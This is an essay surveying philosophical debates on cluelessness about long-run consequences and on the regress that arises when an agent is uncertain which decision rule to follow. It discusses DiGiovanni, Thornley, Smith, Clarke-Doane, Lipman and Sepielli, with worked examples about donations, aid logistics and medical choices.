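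Brian Hedden has a more basic objection to principles that ignore indeterminate comparisons. If two options are incomparable for someone, the reasons on each side are not exactly balanced, so a small reason from elsewhere need not settle the choice. In the donation case, the nets could make future people 15 better off or 75 worse off, and it isn't obvious why a difference of 9 for the two children should decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because a defender of bottom-up bracketing denies that an indeterminate comparison provides any reason at all. They argue for bracketing on the grounds that it gives sensible verdicts about cases like this one. That gives it some support as a theory of choice, but it isn't evidence that people who use it achieve better total consequences.

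The verdict can also depend on how the agent divides the beneficiaries. Suppose the nets would make one future region better off by exactly 40 and another worse off by between 20 and 90. If she treats the future as a single beneficiary, the comparison is indeterminate, so she sets it aside and buys the nets. If she treats the regions separately, each comparison is determinate, so the bottom-up version keeps both. The nets' total advantage could then be anything from −41 to 29, and she gets no verdict. The top-down version fails too, because counting the two children with the first region favours the nets, while counting them with the second favours the wish.

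Kollin and colleagues consider dividing value by person, by short episode in a person's life, or by region of space and time. Dividing by region avoids the problem that a donor's choice affects who will be born. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing usually favours helping people in the near future, because agents tend to be more clueless about distant effects. The two-region example suggests that this conclusion must be supported by a reason for choosing one division over another.

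### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least list many of the relevant possibilities, such as population growth and extinction. DiGiovanni's argument begins with *unawareness*. People have never conceived of many possible outcomes, and they can describe others, such as "civilisation spreads into space", only too vaguely to say how good they would be. His argument has three premises:

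- The normative premise is that to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise is that if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no reason to expect this of either act, or to expect the two to be equal.
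- The empirical premise is that people's understanding of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. In reply to a reader, DiGiovanni said this is probably true at present, but that much better evidence and theories could change it for some choices.

The normative premise rules out preferring an act merely because it seems good by some familiar test. It does not require anyone to calculate expected values or to know what the idealised self would conclude. Some critics reject the premise because they think some acts obviously do more good than others, so an argument that implies otherwise must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that people cannot perceive total consequences directly. A belief about which act has better total consequences is only as reliable as the beliefs about consequences behind it,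 and those consequences are too complex to weigh by intuition.

Part of his support for the empirical premise is that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good or bad. They probably haven't found all such considerations yet. Kollin and colleagues add that an agent can group all the possibilities she has missed into a "catch-all", but has no principled way to decide how probable it is.

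MacAskill and others have replied that since nobody knows whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, people should treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing this is different from knowing that the good and bad consequences are equal. Discovering a new consequence should change what people expect of the others, which would upset any exact balance. A reader, Robi Rahman, asked why people shouldn't then correct their estimates in the direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests several directions, and that how to combine them is ambiguous.

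Richard Ngo is concerned that the argument proves too much, since people also make everyday decisions with crude models and missing information. DiGiovanni answers that a person is clueless only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A family choosing a holiday might have to fill in many details, but most reasonable ways of doing so could still favour the same place.

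### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026, the EA Forum published a selection of replies to DiGiovanni from an essay competition as part of its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, did not award a special prize of up to $50,000 and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is informed but hardly neutral, because all three had written papers or essays arguing that cluelessness is a real problem.

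Elliott Thornley argues that an altruist can have an impartial reason to choose at random. Suppose a donor must store a shipment of vaccine before an outbreak. A northern depot would save 80 lives if the outbreak is in the north and none if it is in the south, and a southern depot would do the reverse. A depot in the capital would save 5 lives either way. If the probability of a northern outbreak could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, neither regional depot beats the capital throughout the range, so maximality permits the capital. But tossing a coin to choose between north and south saves 40 lives in expectation whatever the probability is, so the donor has an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to the capital.

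Thornley generalises this result. Under standard assumptions, if an act does not have the highest expected value on any probability function in the set, some random mixture of other acts beats it on every function. If an act is the single best on at least one function, nothing beats it on every function, so he suggests choosing an act like this. To find one, a donor could use the probabilities she would give if forced to name exact numbers. She would then behave much like an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

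If Thornley is right, DiGiovanni's three premises do not imply that no act is ever preferable to another. In *Results*, one judge calls the argument "really neat" but doubts that being best on a single function should count for much. An act can be best on one function and terrible on another. In the vaccine example, the northern depot is best if the probability is 0.99, but saves less than one life in expectation if it is 0.01. The judge would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views, and also questions whether people can identify these acts in practice and whether they have to prefer randomising.

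Magnus Vinding criticises maximality for being all or nothing. If the nets have the higher expected value under 999 probability functions and the wish has it under one, the rule ranks neither gift above the other. He proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected values by the average width of those ranges.

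In the donation case, the value of the nets ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15, and the wish is worth exactly 6. The formula gives $(-15-6)/45$, or about −0.47, a moderate preference for the wish. If the probability that resources run out with the nets were between 0.1 and 0.6, instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the result would be 0.04, a very slight preference for the nets. The result depends heavily on the endpoints of the range. One judge objects that these endpoints are "hopelessly fuzzy", so people could not even tell how strongly to prefer one act.

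The other second-prize essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends bottom-up bracketing. Its author argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the case of Ida, Ben and Cal, Ida can complain about plan B, while neither Ben nor Cal has a determinate complaint about plan A. On this view, plan B's larger total is no reason to override Ida, because a total is not a person anyone could harm.

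One judge moved towards bottom-up bracketing after reading the essay, but another judge thought the verdict depends on how people are identified. Suppose "Twiggy" is the name for whoever would get 20 under plan B, which is Cal in state 1 and Ben in state 2. Plan A would certainly give Twiggy nothing instead of 20, so Twiggy has a determinate complaint much larger than Ida's. The same formula applied to the same outcomes now favours B. A defender could reply that Twiggy is only a description and that Ben and Cal are the real people. That reply is harder to make about future generations, because the donor can identify them only by description.

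Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) questions the empirical premise. It is unclear how coarse our understanding can be before it no longer supports a best guess, and Buhler argues that an impartial preference is justified in at least some contrived situations. DiGiovanni's answer to Ngo supplies a test for this, but people can disagree about which ways of filling in the details are arbitrary. Buhler's cases would refute the claim that nobody could ever have an impartial preference, but they would not show that a donor choosing between real charities has one.

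### Acting on other values

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to reasons that depend on the total consequences for everyone. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to look after their families and neighbours. For example, a charity director might consider exaggerating its results to raise more money. She cannot work out whether this would do more good than harm over the next thousand years, but she can still reject it because it would be a lie.

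These other reasons also affect whether people can safely ignore the problem. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) begins with the thought that if no act is better than any other, nobody loses anything by assuming that the argument is wrong. It concedes that DiGiovanni has a convincing answer, which is that someone with other reasons for acting may override them if she wrongly assumes that she can judge total consequences. The director, for example, might tell the lie because she is confident that it will do more good.

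Relying on other values is different from using a fallback rule to pursue the original objective. Liz uses expected utility because she thinks it is the best available way to promote actual utility. The director refuses to lie because honesty matters to her in its own right, not because she has found it a good guide to total consequences. In Smith's hierarchy, the only guide she can still use for her impartial objective is the last one, which permits anything she can do. She then chooses among the permitted acts on the basis of honesty.

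Someone could still buy mosquito nets for such a reason, such as compassion for the children who would otherwise die. But her reason would affect her other choices. If she cared most about people near her, she might help one neighbour instead of several strangers, even when she was sure helping the strangers would do more good in the short term. A donor who used bracketing and counted everyone equally would help the strangers.

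Hedden's objection also applies here. If the impartial reasons on both sides are strong but can't be weighed against each other, they aren't exactly tied, so a small extra reason need not settle the choice. The donor who favours her neighbour therefore has to assume that reasons she can't weigh can be ignored, which is bracketing applied to values instead of beneficiaries. The director doesn't need this assumption if she thinks lying is wrong whatever the consequences.

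## What if the agent cannot tell which fallback is best?

A donor who doesn't know which gift would do the most good can find several fallback rules in the debate about cluelessness. She could use maximality, either version of bracketing, or a heuristic that ignores the far future. Philosophers disagree about which is best, and she doesn't know which to use. If she looks for a rule for choosing between them, she may be unsure about that rule too.

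Smith's hierarchy of decision guides has the same problem. An agent should use the highest-ranked guide she can, but she can't follow this advice if she doesn't know how the guides rank.

### Precepts, maxims and counsels

Smith's solution is to add more layers. An agent who is unsure how to rank the decision guides can rank them with a *precept*, and she should use the highest-ranked precept she can. If she is unsure how the precepts rank, she can rank them with a *maxim*. She can rank the maxims with a *counsel*, and so on without end. As Graham explains it, her guidance comes from the first level at which she is no longer uncertain.

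Take Gwen, the aid officer who has no idea how likely snow is. If she looks only at worst outcomes, she will hire the ferry, and if she minimises her maximum regret, she will send the tracked vehicles. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the guide about worst outcomes ranks higher. Suppose the precepts, from the top, are these (the wording is invented):

- Rank the guides by the correct standard.
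- Put first the guide with the highest expected merit, given the standards that might be correct.
- Put first the guide that is most likely to rank highest.

Gwen doesn't know the correct standard, so she can't use the top precept. She can't use the next one either, because she can't say how much better one guide would be than the other. But she can use the last precept, which requires only that she know which guide she finds more likely to be better. She therefore puts the guide about worst outcomes first and hires the ferry, though she is still unsure which guide is better.

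Suppose she also doubts the precepts. Perhaps a more cautious precept should outrank the last one, such as "put first the guide that would do the least harm if it were the wrong one". She thinks this would favour minimising regret. She needs a maxim to choose between the two precepts, and she is confident that her best one is to follow the precept that experienced colleagues follow. They follow the cautious one, so she sends the tracked vehicles. She has made a different choice without changing her beliefs about snow or transport.

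Smith complained that using guides to correct errors demands too much knowledge, but she decides that this difficulty is less serious for the present structure. She also admits that the structure is incomplete. In a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, she writes that each new layer gives agents something else to be uncertain about, "creating new problems as the price for solving the original one". An agent who is uncertain at every level gets no guidance, and Smith has found no way to prevent this, so the theory fails her own requirement of Guidance Adequacy. She accepts that such agents exist but thinks they are a tiny minority of "deeper thinkers", and concludes that they lack autonomy because they cannot turn their values into a choice.

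Graham suspects that there are more of them, because the questions become more abstract at each level and he expects people to become less sure of the answers. He and Smith may have different people in mind. Most aid officers would never ask how the guides rank, and would take one for granted. But precepts and maxims are meant for people who have asked and remain unsure, and Graham's point is serious for them. If half of the people who reach each level settle there, fewer than one in a thousand are still unsure after ten levels. But if a quarter settle at the first level, a ninth of the rest at the second, a sixteenth of the rest at the third, and so on, half of all these people never settle. Clarke-Doane calls Smith's claim a sociological conjecture, and Graham has no survey to support his own. Clarke-Doane also finds it unsettling that, on Smith's view, people could lose the ability to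 decide just by thinking too hard about ethics.

### Does knowing what one ought to do settle what to do?

Clarke-Doane's main argument is more radical. He claims that no moral theory can settle what to do, even for someone who knows every moral fact. He starts from *normative pluralism*, roughly the view that every moral theory people might have adopted is true of its own subject matter. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. A community with different moral views might have used "ought" for a different property, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", and by that standard we should not kill the one. Someone who knows both facts can still wonder which standard to act on. Learning that she ought to follow "ought" doesn't help her, because it is equally true that she ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

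In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) holds that the argument works even without pluralism. Hardly anyone denies that maximising utility is a property, whatever they call it. Even if moral properties had no such rivals, an agent could still ask whether to let them guide her behaviour at all. Clarke-Doane adds that giving some properties priority because they are more natural only repeats the problem, since the agent can then ask whether to follow the more natural ones.

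He concludes that the question of what to do is not a question of fact. People answer it by forming an intention, which is different from a belief. He also thinks they can decide without moral knowledge, since moral sceptics, who doubt every moral claim, still deliberate and act much as other people do. If he is right, Smith's endlessly uncertain agents need not have lost their autonomy.

Critics can object that Clarke-Doane has changed the subject, because asking what to do is the same as asking what one ought to do, in some sense of "ought". He has three replies. First, if the two questions are the same, the reason may be that "ought" merely expresses a decision, which would support his conclusion. Second, he says nobody has shown that it is incoherent to know what one ought to do and still wonder what to do. Third, even if it were incoherent, the person would still have to do something.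 The third reply is weak, because having to act doesn't show that there is a further question to answer.

The argument works against anyone who expects a theory to make the decision for her, but Smith asked only that the agent be able to derive a choice from the theory. Clarke-Doane grants that someone with true beliefs can do this and still not know whether to act on the theory. No further guide or precept could help her, because she lacks an intention, not information. So as a criticism of Smith's hierarchy, the argument does change the question. It is more useful to people whose uncertainty never ends, because it implies that they can decide without first believing that some rule is correct. But it doesn't help them decide well, since Gwen would settle what to do whether she formed an intention to send the lorries or to leave the grain in the warehouse.

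### Deliberating about how much to deliberate

Economists face a similar regress because thinking takes time and effort. In 1967 Leonard Savage noted that under expected utility theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should calculate it, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize. Economists could assume that people weigh the time and effort of thinking and choose the best method of deciding, but people who can't find the best act may not be able to find the best method either.

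Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the problem with a choice between $100 and an option whose payoff is hard to compute. For instance, the option might pay nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so her information determines the payoff, but she doesn't know whether the number is prime.

Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the number is prime. The second option is then worth $120 on average. If she tested the number first, she would always choose the better option and make $160 on average, so the test is worth up to $40 to her. But she doesn't know how much of her time it would take. If that time is equally likely to cost her $10 or $80, the average is $45, and she should skip the test. If she could find out the cost beforehand, she would run the test only when it was $10, which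 would gain her $30 half the time. Finding out the cost is therefore worth up to $15, but she may not know how long that would take either.

Lipman asks whether an economist could ever write down a complete list of her options. The list starts with her possible acts. The economist adds every procedure she could use to reduce her uncertainty about them, such as testing the number. She may also be uncertain about these procedures, so the economist adds procedures for investigating them, and so on. Let $S$ be all her uncertainty about the options in a list $D$, and let $D(S)$ be the acts together with every procedure that could reduce that uncertainty. The list is complete when it reaches a *fixed point*, where

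$$D = D(S)$$

and there is nothing left to add.

This happens quickly if, for example, the agent knows exactly how long it takes to find out the cost of the test and has no doubts about any other option. The list is then complete once it includes finding out the cost. Lipman considers it too strong to assume that people's uncertainty always stops after a finite number of levels.

When the list keeps growing, even an infinite sequence of levels may not complete it. For example, the agent could plan to make one check from the first level, one from the second, and so on until it feels satisfied. Every option listed so far uses checks only up to some finite level, so the list contains all of this plan's checks but not the plan itself. The economist has to add the plan, which creates new uncertainty about how well it would work, and the list starts growing again. Lipman proves that the list is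 eventually complete if the economist continues far enough past the infinite sequence, through "transfinite" steps. The proof assumes a limit on how much information a single computation can use, but that limit can be infinite. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if each computation uses finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty and has finitely many possible results, and if the number of computations in a procedure has a finite limit.

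Lipman uses this result to argue that economists can consistently describe people as having limited abilities and yet choosing what they see as the best method of deciding. Only the economist has to go through the sequence, and the agent then chooses whichever option on the completed list seems best to her.

The result is much less useful to the agent herself. Lipman proves that a complete list exists without showing how to construct one, and he takes her view of her options as given, however mistaken it is. That view can depend on how someone presents the problem to her. Lipman imagines an agent with 45,000 strategies listed in rows. She will probably notice if the second strategy is always better than the first, but she may choose the first if the better one is in row 20,000. He also notes that no procedure can resolve an agent's uncertainty about that same procedure, so she can't become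 certain by calculation that she stopped thinking at the right time. If she takes the bet on the 500-digit number without testing it, Lipman's model describes her as having thought this best, and it provides no grounds for telling her that she should have thought for longer.

### Ways of stopping

In daily life, people do stop deliberating about how to decide, usually without much thought. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin describes the regress problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

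On Smith's account, the agent stops when she reaches a settled belief. In *Should you look before you leap*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli explains why this usually happens early. He would not bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, so in a sense he is uncertain about them, but he can play a chord without thinking. On a banjo he feels unsure and has to work the chord out. People need a rule only for doubts they are conscious of, and those doubts tend to run out.

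An agent can lose her doubts for bad reasons, though. Sepielli imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. Then she drinks some coffee, or hears a rousing song, and prescribes it with confidence. This should not comfort the child's parents any more than if she had prescribed it despite her doubts. A settled belief is a good place to stop only if the agent has good grounds for it, and feeling confident doesn't show that she does.

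People can also settle on a rule that others consider mistaken. Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do*, describes Solomon, who must decide whether to jail a murderer, Norman, when the only purpose would be retribution. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a weak but sufficient reason. If it is no reason at all, jailing Norman would be horribly wrong. According to a book on moral uncertainty, Solomon should free Norman because wrongly jailing him would be much worse than wrongly freeing him, the same reasoning that favoured the safer drug for Sue's patient. Solomon finds this advice crazy, decides it is rational to do whatever is most probably right, and jails Norman.

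If the book's author insists that Solomon acted irrationally, she ignores his beliefs about rationality, even though she offered her rule to help people act sensibly given their own uncertainty. If she approves of what he did, she accepts a choice that is irrational under her own theory. One could say that both verdicts are correct, each for its own level of uncertainty. Solomon would then be rational in one respect and irrational in another, but he would still have to decide whether to jail Norman or free him.

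An agent that cannot tell which rule is best can still know what to do if all the rules lead to the same act. Suppose the ferry could carry only 35 tonnes, instead of 50. Gwen would then send the tracked vehicles whether she looked at worst outcomes, minimised her maximum regret or treated snow and a clear pass as equally likely. This is the most secure way to stop, but it works only if her list includes every rule she takes seriously. Adding Hurwicz's rule with a weight of more than two thirds on the best outcome would end the agreement, because that rule favours the lorries. With the original 50-tonne ferry, even the two rules she started with disagree.

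When the rules disagree, a designer can choose between them in advance. The aid agency might instruct its officers to send tracked vehicles whenever they don't know how likely snow is. Officers who accept the agency's authority then need no precepts. The regress moves to the agency, which still has to rank the rules, but it has more time than Gwen and may have records to consult. The instruction can fail in situations the agency didn't foresee. For example, tracked vehicles may not get through if an avalanche has blocked the pass.

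In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney defends a philosophical counterpart of the fixed rule. He argues that, because of the regress, we must accept that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. He thinks the *enkratic principle* is the only one we need. It roughly requires people to act on their own beliefs about what they ought to do. Critics can judge Solomon by such a norm whether or not he accepts it. But if he doubts the norm, it can't guide him any more than the book did.

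The agent can also choose without a rule, which Sepielli calls taking a leap. He points out that leaps are rarely random. The doctor may not know whether to prescribe the medicine, but she knows not to give the child turpentine. Someone who leaps is usually following a rule she hasn't examined, such as doing whatever seems most likely to be right. If she first compares that rule with the alternatives, she can give some weight to each one she finds plausible instead of acting on only one. Sepielli therefore thinks it is better to leap after considering more levels of rules, though he admits that this only postpones the risky choice.

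He supports this with a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that more evidence almost always has some value for the person deciding, assuming that getting it uses no resources. Reflection takes time, so the agent faces Lipman's problem again and has to judge whether another round of thought is worth the time. A leap is easiest to defend when she has already excluded the terrible options and has little time left. If the grain must leave within the hour, Gwen could reasonably toss a coin between the ferry and the tracked vehicles. If she has until tomorrow, she should first ask for a weather forecast, which might let her use a better guide than the coin.
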